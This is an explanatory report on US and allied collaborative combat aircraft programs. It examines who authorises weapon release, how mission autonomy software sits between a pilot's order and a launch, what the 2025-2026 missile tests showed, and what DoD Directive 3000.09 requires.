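# Who Decides to Fire: Engagement Authority and Oversight in Collaborative Combat Aircraft

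## What are collaborative combat aircraft, and what is an engagement decision?

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet built to fly missions with crewed combat aircraft. Until a few years ago, most people called the idea a "loyal wingman". The operator, who commands the jet, may sit in a fighter, in a larger control aircraft or on the ground. The US Air Force sees possible uses for CCAs in air-to-air combat, strikes on ground targets, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), a short briefing for members of Congress.

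Two people on the ground operate an older military drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper over a satellite link, one flying the aircraft and the other working its sensors. A CCA has no such crew. *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, a June 2026 report in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes jets that fly themselves and carry out strikes, reconnaissance or jamming with "minimal direction" from the pilots they accompany. Aerospace America describes the orders as intent-based, meaning the operator states a result, such as keeping enemy fighters away from a tanker, and the software works out the turns, speeds and sensor settings. This would let one person command several aircraft at once.

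A guided missile also flies itself, but it flies once, at a target that somebody chose at or before launch. A CCA carries missiles and can wait, turn back, take a new task and land, so sending it out and firing its weapons are separate decisions, perhaps an hour apart. The distinction between the two is less clear for cheaper CCAs. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wanted the second batch of CCAs to cost perhaps half as much as the first. In *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* (Tirpak, 2025), industry officials said a CCA at that price would be closer to a reusable cruise missile than to a stealthy, survivable wingman.

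Air forces want these aircraft mainly to enlarge their fleets. The US fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because crewed aircraft cost so much, while China has built up long-range missiles and air defences that make it harder for American fighters to control the sky. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials put the price of a CCA at roughly a third of a crewed fighter's, so the Air Force could buy many more and use them to overwhelm or confuse an enemy's defences. Using CCAs also puts fewer pilots at risk. Tirpak reports that David Alexander, president of the manufacturer General Atomics, said on a panel that there is little time to produce more crews as well as more aircraft.

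Part of the saving comes from flying the aircraft rarely. The Air Force expects to do most CCA training in simulators and to keep some airframes in crates until wartime, which cuts maintenance but gives pilots less experience of flying beside the real aircraft. Some people in the industry question the economics. Stealth raises the price of an aircraft, but one official told Tirpak that CCAs without a certain amount of it would be "expensive cannon fodder", since they would not survive long enough to supply the numbers the Air Force is paying for.

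### The US Air Force program

The Air Force buys CCAs in batches called increments. On June 17, 2026, it awarded Increment 1 production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44. The prototypes' designations began with a Y, as in YFQ-42A. The contracts cover the first three production lots. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, told reporters that the unit cost is classified but is at or below the goal of a third of an F-35's price, or roughly $30 million.

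Officials have given several figures for the size of the fleet. When the U.S. Air Force announced the contracts in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, it planned to buy more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade and to field about 1,000 in all. The larger figure dates from 2023, when planners assumed two CCAs for each of about 500 advanced crewed fighters. In September 2026, Meink announced a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

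Together, the goals for 2030 and 2032 imply about 350 deliveries in two or three years. For the first full purchase, the Air Force asked for $996.5 million in its 2027 budget, which would buy about 33 Increment 1 aircraft at $30 million each. The 2032 figure is best read as an ambition that depends on later budgets and on factories that have only just started work.

No CCA is in operational service yet. As of December 2, 2026, the Air Force expected the first to enter service around the end of the decade (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). An Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is working out how squadrons would use them, and the Air Force has chosen Beale Air Force Base in California as its preferred home for a unit ready to deploy at short notice.

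Pilots of the F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, will be the first to command CCAs from the air. The Air Force told Congress in 2025 that the F-22 "remains the threshold platform for CCA", meaning the main fighter it wants to pair with them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*. TWZ reported that a separate program will buy and install the control kits. The F-35 and the future F-47 are to follow, and the service is also testing a portable ground control station. The number of CCAs one pilot would command is still unsettled. Trevithick cites past proposals ranging from three to eight per crewed fighter.

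Nine companies, which the Air Force has not named, are refining concepts for Increment 2, and the service expects to have about six designs in 2027 before it pays for prototypes. The options run from cheap aircraft that commanders could accept losing to what officials call "exquisite" ones, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force plans downselect for second CCA batch next year* (2026). Helfrich prefers the phrase "optionally attritable", meaning that a commander could keep a CCA for a long service life or sacrifice it in a single mission, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force could tap up to 6 vendors for second increment* (2026). The engine contracts reflect how open the choice is, with four teams developing small engines of 1,400 to 1,600 pounds of thrust and two companies working on engines of 5,000 to 6,000 pounds.

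### Other services and other countries

The US Navy wants CCAs that can operate from aircraft carriers. In 2025, Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman were working on concepts for the Navy, and Lockheed Martin was working on the control system. The Marine Corps has flown the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a small jet drone made by Kratos, since 2023 and is building its first CCA effort around it. Trevithick reported that both services are coordinating closely with the Air Force on common controls, so that an operator in one service could take over another service's drone mid-mission. Such handovers would make it harder to determine who is in command at a given moment.

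Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat in Australia. It first flew in 2021 and is among the most mature designs outside the United States. The Australian government committed money to an operational version in December 2025, after an MQ-28 shot down a target drone in a test.

China paraded several types of large uncrewed combat jet through Beijing in September 2025, but it has published little about how they work with crewed fighters or who approves their use of weapons. Russia's nearest equivalent is the S-70 Okhotnik, a heavy flying-wing drone that first flew in 2019 and is meant to accompany the Su-57 fighter. In October 2024 one came down in Ukraine, apparently shot down by a Russian fighter after its operators lost control.

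In Europe, Airbus is preparing a version of the Valkyrie with European mission software for the German air force, with a target date of 2029. The German company Helsing presented its own jet, the CA-1 Europa, in September 2025. Allied interest is growing, according to *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies* (Newdick, 2026), and the US Air Force's European command is trying to ensure that a wide mix of future aircraft can work together.

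### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, from choosing the target to the weapon's effect. Pilots must find and identify a target before they can choose it, so the table begins before the engagement itself and divides a long-range air-to-air attack into eight steps. In real attacks, steps overlap, and a pilot may return to an earlier one when the situation changes.

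| Step | What happens | Who does it in a crewed fighter today |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks up an object in the air | Machine; the pilot sets where the radar searches |
| Track | Software joins successive detections into one object with a position, course and speed | Machine |
| Identify | The crew establishes whether the object is hostile | Shared; equipment supplies evidence, and a pilot or an air controller makes the call |
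| Select | The pilot settles on one target and a weapon for it | Shared; software can rank the targets, and the pilot picks |
| Gain permission | The pilot confirms that the orders in force allow the shot | Human |
| Launch | The missile leaves the aircraft | Shared; the pilot presses the release, and a computer calculates the range and runs the firing sequence |
| Guide | The missile flies to the target | Machine |
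| Assess | The pilot judges whether the shot worked and whether to fire again | Shared; sensors show whether the target is still flying |

Crewed fighters have used much of this automation for decades. The US Navy's F-14 entered service in the 1970s with a radar that could track 24 aircraft, rank them by threat and guide missiles at six of them at once. The AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, steers by its own instruments and by updates from the fighter that fired it. It then switches on a small radar in its nose and steers itself through the last seconds of the attack without further help from the fighter or its pilot.

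Identification is harder to hand over. A fighter can send a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and it can compare a radar return with stored signatures of known types. Neither method is conclusive. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, an airliner, or a friend with a broken transponder. Rules of engagement, the orders governing when, where and against whom forces may use weapons, therefore set a standard of positive identification. This standard defines how certain the shooter must be of the target's identity, and somebody has to judge whether the evidence meets it.

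Sometimes the rules already authorize a pilot to shoot at anything that meets certain conditions, and sometimes the pilot must first get permission from a controller. A CCA adds another step, release consent, which is the human permission required before the weapon can launch. In a crewed fighter, giving that consent and pressing the release button are almost the same act. In a CCA they are separate, because the person who consents is in another aircraft or on the ground and knows only what the datalink transmits about the target.

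### What the software does, and where the human comes in

Two kinds of software run on a CCA. Flight autonomy, which an unarmed cargo drone would also need, keeps the aircraft flying safely and follows a commanded path. By itself, it performs none of the eight steps. Mission autonomy turns a tactical order into manoeuvres, sensor use and proposed or executed attacks, so it can have a part in every step from detection to assessment. Arguments about whether a CCA "decides" to fire are about mission autonomy.

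The Air Force deliberately keeps flight-critical software separate from mission software. Brig. Gen. Jason Voorheis, then in charge of the program, argued at the conference Tirpak covered that this allows the service to bring in new technology faster. The Air Force also buys mission autonomy separately from the aircraft. Six companies may supply it under a common technical standard that the government owns, and three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) have funding for a first six-month round of competition. The U.S. Air Force said in June that it plans to pick a primary supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027, but that it can license software from any of the six at any point over six years. Two identical-looking FQ-44s could therefore handle the same order differently, or one jet could behave differently after an update, so pilots may have to relearn how the aircraft behaves.

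Once a target has been selected, a weapon system with a "human in the loop" waits for a person to approve the engagement before launching, while one with a "human on the loop" launches unless a person stops it. Warships have had humans on the loop for decades. For example, the US Navy's Phalanx gun can fire at incoming missiles automatically while a sailor watches.

The practical difference appears when the human does not respond, perhaps because the pilot is dodging a missile or the radio link has failed. A CCA with a human on the loop then shoots, while one with a human in the loop holds fire, and the likely result of holding fire is a missed chance or a lost aircraft.

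According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons", and only a human operator may decide to release one. In the same announcement, Gen. Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most critical weapons programs, praised the aircraft's ability to run the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements can both be true, but how much the pilot decides depends on the parameters. If the pilot has picked out one particular enemy aircraft, the software is doing little more than a fighter's fire-control computer does now. If the parameters are a block of airspace and a type of target, the pilot has approved a category and the software picks which aircraft to shoot at.

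"In the loop" doesn't distinguish between those cases, because it describes only the permission step and not who identifies and selects the target. A pilot who studies a radar track for a minute and a pilot who taps "approve" on a target that software found, identified and ranked first have both given consent. Time pressure will push pilots towards the second. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that the service could overwhelm people with data once it connects all these aircraft, and that choosing what to shoot would have to become largely intuitive, as Trevithick reported. Making that choice easy for the pilot probably means letting the software do more of the sorting beforehand.

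When a CCA fires, who really chose the target: the operator who consented, the commanders who wrote the rules, or the software that proposed it? And if the choice was bad, would anyone notice in time to stop it?

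## What happens between a pilot's order and a missile launch?

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants a CCA to attack an enemy fighter. The pilot gives the order on a cockpit screen, and a datalink carries it to the CCA. The mission autonomy plans the attack, the flight autonomy flies it, and the aircraft sends the missile its target data and launch command. Several companies build these parts. After the pilot gives the order, a human takes part only if the designers have provided for it.

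### From the cockpit to the weapon

In early tests the screen was a tablet. On October 21, 2025, an F-22 pilot used one to direct an MQ-20 Avenger over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The MQ-20 is an older General Atomics jet drone that stands in for CCAs in experiments. The companies involved are not sure that tablets will last. In TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, Michael Atwood of General Atomics, who had flown in a jet with one, said it was "really hard to fly the airplane" while also thinking about a second aircraft. In the same article, John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, said a touch screen might be the quickest way to start experimenting but perhaps not where the Air Force would end up.

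Whatever replaces the tablet will also determine which orders a pilot can give. In a second F-22 and MQ-20 flight, the pilot could move the drone's waypoints, direct tactical manoeuvres, send it on a combat air patrol or have it engage an airborne threat, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026). An order to engage a threat leaves the software much more to decide than a change of waypoint, which leaves it almost nothing. If the menu has no option between "attack this track" and "patrol this area", the pilot has to choose one, even when neither is quite what they mean.

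The order travels as a digital message. For the October 2025 flight, engineers put an L3Harris software-defined radio in each aircraft and connected the F-22's radio through GRACE, a computing module that makes it easier to add new software to the fighter. The drone also sends messages back, but it can report a problem with an order only if someone has written a message for that problem, whereas a human wingman can question a strange order over the radio.

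The aircraft's mission autonomy software breaks the order into tasks. To attack a fighter, it has to plan a path into missile range, decide how close to get, point the sensors and estimate when a shot is likely to hit. It then sends flight commands to the flight autonomy software, which operates the engine and control surfaces.

Tests of the YFQ-42A in February 2026 illustrate the two layers. The jet can take off and land at the push of a button using flight autonomy alone. During the first flights with Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace, a person on the ground sent commands for more than four hours. Sidekick interpreted each command and directed the aircraft to execute it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. A command such as "turn to this heading" needs hardly any interpreting, but "keep those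 fighters away from the tanker" needs a lot, because the aircraft could get in their way, lock its radar on them to threaten them, or shoot.

In the last step, the aircraft must give its missile the target's position and movement before launch. The Air Force has separate technical standards for weapons, including the Universal Armament Interface. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately* (Taylor, 2025) lists this interface among the architectures that the service is trying to bring together.

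The system has to check for release consent somewhere along this path. If the mission software makes the check, the same software that proposes an attack also determines whether it has permission, and one faulty update could damage both functions. If a separate part of the aircraft blocks the launch until a human command arrives, an error in the mission software alone can't fire a missile. The U.S. Air Force has promised human control over release, but when it announced the first CCA missile shot, it didn't explain which part of the system makes the check.

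### Who writes the behaviour

The common standard for CCA mission software is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). A reference architecture lays out the parts of a system and the messages that pass between them, and companies then build the parts. According to ExecutiveGov, A-GRA defines the interface that lets autonomy software move from one type of uncrewed aircraft to another, and the Air Force now publishes the standard openly so that industry can design to it.

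Three groups share the software work, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. A consortium that includes the Air Force wrote the standard interfaces, some reference code and a developer kit. Mission autonomy companies use the kit to write behaviours. The aircraft makers, Anduril and General Atomics, integrate the mission and flight software into their jets. If an FQ-42 running Sidekick turned towards the wrong aircraft, Collins would have written the manoeuvre, General Atomics would have connected it to the sensors and controls, and the government would own the rules for the messages in between.

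A-GRA standardizes those messages but not how programs act on them, so two programs could accept the same order to engage but fire different numbers of missiles or wait different lengths of time for a better shot.

An aircraft's mission software can be changed quickly, even in flight. In February 2026 a YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and performed a series of test tasks. Anduril then switched the jet to its own software, Lattice, which repeated the tasks before the aircraft landed. *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (ASDNews, 2026), Anduril's announcement of the flight, describes the test points as representative of future missions. The flight demonstrated that two companies' products can run on one aircraft, but it was much weaker evidence that they would make similar decisions in combat, because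 neither faced an enemy.

Some of the claims about speed come from the laboratory. According to Taylor, Col. John Dayton, who works on Air Force mission systems, told a conference that swapping the human-machine interface once took four months and now takes under five hours. In *Beyond the Airframe* (2026), Ben Bradley, a former F-16 pilot who now works for Shield AI, expects mission software upgrades to take weeks, compared with years for hardware. According to the A-GRA project page, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the military will be able to send new behaviours to its whole uncrewed fleet at once. This would help if an enemy found a weakness in the old tactics, but it would also spread a bad behaviour just as fast.

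Nobody yet knows whose software most of the first production aircraft will carry. In February 2026 the Air Force was testing Sidekick on the YFQ-42A and Hivemind on the YFQ-44A, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026). At the time, it planned to finish choosing mission autonomy software by the end of the year, according to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*. It now plans to pick a primary supplier in summer 2027.

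The contracts give squadrons some influence over the result, because operators' feedback and combat performance affect the companies' award fees, according to GovCon Wire. If the Air Force measured combat performance by counting kills and ignoring wrongly chosen targets, it would favour software that proposes shots readily.

### Who did what in the tests

The clearest public account of a CCA engagement comes from Australia, where an MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with an AIM-120 missile in December 2025. Boeing's account of the sequence appears in ASDNews' *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat*. Three aircraft took off from different places: the MQ-28, an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar and command aircraft based on an airliner. Once they were in the air, an operator aboard the E-7A took custody of the MQ-28, along with responsibility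 for safety and for overseeing the engagement.

The MQ-28 joined the crewed Super Hornet in formation. The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft, including the E-7A, shared the data. The MQ-28, which was flying itself, then adjusted its position, received authorization from the E-7A and fired.

That division matters because the E-7A operator who consented to the shot was relying on a shared track and on the judgement of a crew in another aircraft about what the target was. For decades, controllers have cleared pilots to shoot at aircraft that the controllers see only on a screen, but the pilot who fires can still notice that something looks wrong and hold off. In the Australian test, the aircraft that fired had no pilot aboard to do this.

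The first American shot came on July 10, 2026, the date of the photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026). Before the shot, testers flew a YFQ-44A with an inert missile to see how the jet handled, then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon and confirmed in a simulated environment that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely.

In Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, Anduril vice president Mark Shushnar said the jet took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, Lattice "ingested a target track", an operator tasked the aircraft to engage the target, and the aircraft fired an AIM-120 "as instructed". Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, added that the missile had been tracking the target, but declined to give more details.

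The target was digital, so no real aircraft was in the missile's path. Nobody needed to identify the target because the testers had made it up, and the software received a finished track instead of having to find one. The operator gave consent by tasking the YFQ-44A to engage, and the aircraft then handled the attack and the launch. It is hard to judge from Shushnar's sentence how much the aircraft worked out for itself between the order and the launch.

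By contrast, the Australian shot used a real jet-powered drone as its target, as did a Turkish test earlier in December 2025, in which a Kizilelma uncrewed fighter fired a missile at a target drone (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). A real target has to show up on someone's radar and can fly somewhere unexpected, so it is a better test of the early steps of an engagement, even if everyone involved already knows what it is.

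The YFQ-42A followed in November 2026, firing an AIM-120 over the Navy's China Lake weapons range in California (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). Its target was also digital (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

The internal weapons bay was new. Opening the doors and getting a missile safely clear of the aircraft is a hard mechanical problem, but it tells us little about engagement authority. The bay may matter more later, because carrying missiles inside keeps a jet's radar signature small, and Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, expects these aircraft to work at the leading edge of combat. Commanders could send an FQ-42 closer to the enemy than the pilot directing it, and the pilot would then depend heavily on the drone's sensors to know what it was about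 to shoot at.

In early October 2026, between the two American shots, an F-22 pilot controlled a real CCA for the first time. Acting as what the Air Force calls a "quarterback", the pilot gave high-level tactical orders to a single YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). Crewed fighters had flown beside both CCA designs during the summer but had not controlled them, so the operator who ordered the July shot was not in a fighter cockpit.

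American fighter pilots have directed a CCA, and American CCAs have fired missiles, but public accounts don't describe a flight that did both. In war, the Air Force plans to have fighter pilots give release consent while also flying and fighting. The closest test so far is the Australian one, in which the consent came from an operator in a large aircraft who didn't also have to handle a dogfight.

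### What the makers and the Air Force mean by "autonomous"

According to Boeing's list of steps, a crewed fighter identified the target for the MQ-28's shot and a human in another crewed aircraft authorized the shot. Boeing called this an "autonomous weapon engagement". The description is accurate if it means that the aircraft flew itself, manoeuvred for the shot and launched without anyone steering it, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the MQ-28 chose what to destroy.

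The other manufacturers also describe autonomy in broad terms. David Alexander, the president of General Atomics, said of the February 2026 flight that the MQ-20's autonomy could use onboard sensors to "make independent decisions" and carry out commands from the F-22. Those decisions may have been about how to fly a patrol or about which aircraft to treat as a threat, and only the second kind has much to do with engagement authority. Shield AI advertises software that can complete missions "without human intervention". Companies in this market sell autonomy, so they have a strong incentive to make it sound complete.

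The Air Force's assurances about human control have become firmer. In February 2026, when it released the first picture of a YFQ-44A carrying a missile, it said that a human retains authority over weapons release "throughout development and testing" (The Aviationist, *Here's Our First Look At The YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone*, 2026). That wording covers only the test program. After the July shot, the Air Force extended its promise about release decisions to the whole CCA program and added that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times".

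Taken literally, "at all times" is hard to reconcile with Bradley's sales pitch for software that keeps working when "the datalink goes dark", since an operator without a link can't command anything. A more basic problem is that the rest of the promise doesn't define a decision to release a weapon. In ordinary English, that phrase would cover a pilot approving attacks on every hostile aircraft in an area for the next 20 minutes without seeing any of the targets before the missiles launch.

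### How broad can consent be?

Release consent can cover a single shot or an entire area of airspace. The table shows four points in that range, assuming the pilot sets no other conditions. The software decides more in each successive row.

| What the pilot approves | A typical order | What the software still decides |
|---|---|---|
| This shot | "Fire one missile at this track now" | The instant of release and the details of the firing sequence |
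| This target | "Attack this aircraft" | When and from where to fire, how many missiles to use, and whether to fire again |
| This group | "Attack these four aircraft" | Which aircraft to attack first, how to share out the missiles, and which aircraft still belong to the group |
| Anything hostile in this area until this time | "Keep this airspace clear for 20 minutes" | Whether each aircraft that turns up is hostile, and so whether to attack it at all |

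When the pilot approves one shot, the software might wait a second or two for better conditions, but the pilot has looked at a particular track at a particular moment.

After the pilot approves a target, the CCA may need several minutes to get into range. During that time, its sensors may lose the enemy aircraft and pick up something nearby. The software then has to determine whether the old and new tracks are the same aircraft. If it wrongly matches them, the CCA will carry out a valid order against the wrong target. The pilot could catch the error, but only by continuing to watch the target after approving it.

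When a pilot approves a group of aircraft as targets, the software also chooses which people to fire at. A CCA that fires both of its two missiles at four enemy fighters can divide them in ten ways: one missile each at any of six pairs, or both at any one of the four. Most pilots would probably be happy to leave that choice to a machine, since all four are fair targets. It is harder to keep track of which aircraft the pilot approved. If one fighter turns for home and a fifth aircraft joins the remaining three, the software has to work out which of its tracks are the original four.

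Area consent is different in kind because the pilot approves attacks before knowing what the targets will be. A jet flying at about ten miles a minute covers 200 miles in 20 minutes. If the approval lasts that long, an aircraft that enters the area near the end could have been well beyond the pilot's sensors when the pilot gave approval, and no person would have judged it hostile. The software identifies the targets instead, a step that crewed air forces have found the hardest to automate. US policy distinguishes between a specific target group that an operator has selected and a class of targets that the machine sorts through itself.

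Broad consent can be safer than approval for a single shot. Far out over an ocean with no airliners nearby, an order to attack anything that fails several identification checks could put fewer innocent people at risk than one approved shot at a track that somebody has mislabelled. Pilots and commanders can also narrow a broad order with conditions, such as requiring two independent sources of identification or allowing fire only at aircraft that have fired first. The danger depends on how much the software has to judge and how bad a wrong judgement would be in that place.

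Narrow consent also requires more approvals. With four CCAs carrying two missiles each, a pilot could have to make as many as eight separate approvals in one fight, each needing attention and a working link. One approval for the area would cover all eight launches. As fleets grow, this difference will push air forces towards the lower rows of the table, even if nobody intends to hand over the decision.

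The missile tests so far fall near the top of the table. Shushnar described an operator telling the aircraft to engage one target in the July shot, and the E-7A crew authorized an attack on one drone. The plans seem to allow broader consent. Defense.info's *An Update on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) reports that Air Force descriptions include CCAs that operate alone or in swarms without continuous supervision, while operators set mission objectives and "engagement parameters". The patrol and threat-engagement tasks that the F-22 pilot gave to the MQ-20 could also amount to area consent if the software were free to choose which threats to engage. Gen. Dale White's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" could describe any row of the table.

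### What the tests left out

In the Australian and American launches, one CCA fired at one target that everyone involved knew to be a target. Shield AI (2026) reported that its Hivemind software flew two of the Navy's BQM-177A target jets together in December 2025. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the same software flew CCAs in a multi-ship formation in November 2026, using tactics for fights beyond visual range. But the F-22 pilot in October directed only one YFQ-44A, and nothing made public so far involves a fighter pilot handling launch requests from several armed wingmen at once.

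The published accounts of the launches don't mention anyone jamming the datalink. Partial jamming may be worse for release consent than total loss of the link, because an approval could arrive after the situation has changed, or could get through when a later order to cancel doesn't. Engineers can reduce some of this risk by making each approval expire after a few seconds, as long as the CCA can reach a firing position in that time.

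The tests also lacked deception. A real enemy would use decoys, send false radar signals and fly so as to be mistaken for something else. A digital target behaves as programmed, and nobody running the test had a reason to disguise the drone that the MQ-28 shot down. The launches also provide almost no evidence about ambiguous targets, because the Air Force fired in "secluded airspace". That is the right way to test a new weapon safely, but it removes the airliners, neutral aircraft and friendly aircraft with broken transponders that make identification difficult.

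Anduril and Boeing each describe an operator approving an attack, but neither describes an operator refusing one, or withdrawing approval while the aircraft was manoeuvring to fire. The Air Force could test withdrawal cheaply against a digital target. An operator would approve an attack and then cancel it, waiting longer on each run, and the testers would record the latest cancellation that still prevented a launch.

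## What do US rules require before an aircraft may choose its own targets?

Under US policy, the Air Force does not need special permission from the Pentagon's leaders to field an aircraft that attacks four particular enemy fighters on a pilot's order. If the aircraft could instead attack any hostile jet it found in an area, senior officials would normally have to approve it twice. These rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), a rewrite of a directive first issued in 2012. It is an internal order approved by the deputy secretary of defense, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

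The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, a phrase that appears nowhere in its text. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made the same point about the 2012 version, which people inside and outside the Pentagon often mistook for a ban. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 rewrite as a Pentagon official, has defended leaving the phrase out, partly because a strict requirement could apply to weapons the military has relied on for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, lists several of these older systems, including the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defence batteries, which can all select and engage targets under defined conditions.

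The Air Force's promise that a human will decide on every CCA weapon release therefore goes further than the Pentagon's rules require. The service made that promise in public announcements and could drop it without anyone changing the directive.

### Three categories of weapon

The Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous systems are operator-supervised, meaning the operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

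Just Security's July 2026 essay *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop. The match is loose because the Pentagon's categories depend on who selects the target, not on who is watching at launch. In June 2025, Ukrainian operators chose targets on Russian airfields, but their drones could keep going after losing the radio signal. Those drones were probably semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions, even though nobody could have recalled one after the signal was lost.

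In a semi-autonomous system, software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the missile. The operator must keep control over the decision to select targets. A person therefore has to perform only one or two of the eight steps in an air-to-air attack.

The directive also sets no minimum for how much the operator must see, or how long they must look, before selecting a target. On a plain reading, an operator who quickly taps "approve" has selected the target just as much as one who studies it for a minute first. The aircraft would be semi-autonomous in both cases, so it wouldn't need approval from the Pentagon's leaders.

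### How much judgment is appropriate?

The directive requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but its glossary doesn't define that phrase. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over weapons, has criticised the standard as vague. American diplomats have answered that the standard has to be vague. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

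That is a reasonable defence of a policy that has to cover both a ship's gun and a jet. Shooting down a missile over empty ocean calls for much less deliberation than picking out a bomber in airspace full of airliners, and a single rule for both would be too strict in one case or too loose in the other. But such a flexible standard gives outsiders no way to tell whether a particular CCA meets it. If the Air Force decided that approving a 20-minute patrol order was an appropriate level of judgment, a critic could disagree but couldn't cite a specific requirement that the service had violated.

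US rules require a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. A CCA on a 20-minute order, for example, must hold fire in the 21st minute unless it gets that input. The controls must also make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

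The Pentagon accepts that some attacks will go wrong. Its directive requires developers to minimize failures, but defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The definition adds that this doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

### The two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon that doesn't qualify for an exemption needs the approval of all three reviewing officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking US military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the fielding review.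 A working group that includes lawyers, testers and Joint Staff officers supports the officials.

At the development stage, the officials mostly review a design and plans. They must verify that the design allows for human judgment, that its method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the developers must have demonstrated that the controls, training and tactics let people exercise judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the way units use the weapon. A separate section of the directive sets testing duties, which also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

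Fielding means operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments, so the 2026 missile shots would not have needed a fielding review whatever category the aircraft fell into. But if the Air Force rushed a few aircraft to a war, that would count as fielding, even if it called them prototypes.

Any of the under secretaries involved, or the vice chairman, can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive's one-sentence waiver provision does not define urgency, set a time limit or require anyone to tell Congress. The waiver covers only the reviews, so the requirement for appropriate human judgment would still apply, but nobody outside the program would have checked that the aircraft met it. The Air Force is buying CCAs for a large war against a capable enemy, and such a war would almost certainly qualify as urgent.

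Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews without a waiver, under paragraph 1.2.d:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to act autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets for local defence, to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks on bases or platforms with people in them.
- Operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
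- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, which has little bearing on a jet armed with missiles.

An exempt weapon must still go through the ordinary process for buying weapons, including testing and a legal review. Program staff are also supposed to document why it is exempt before formal development and again before fielding. That record would be useful in an investigation, but the directive doesn't require anyone to publish it.

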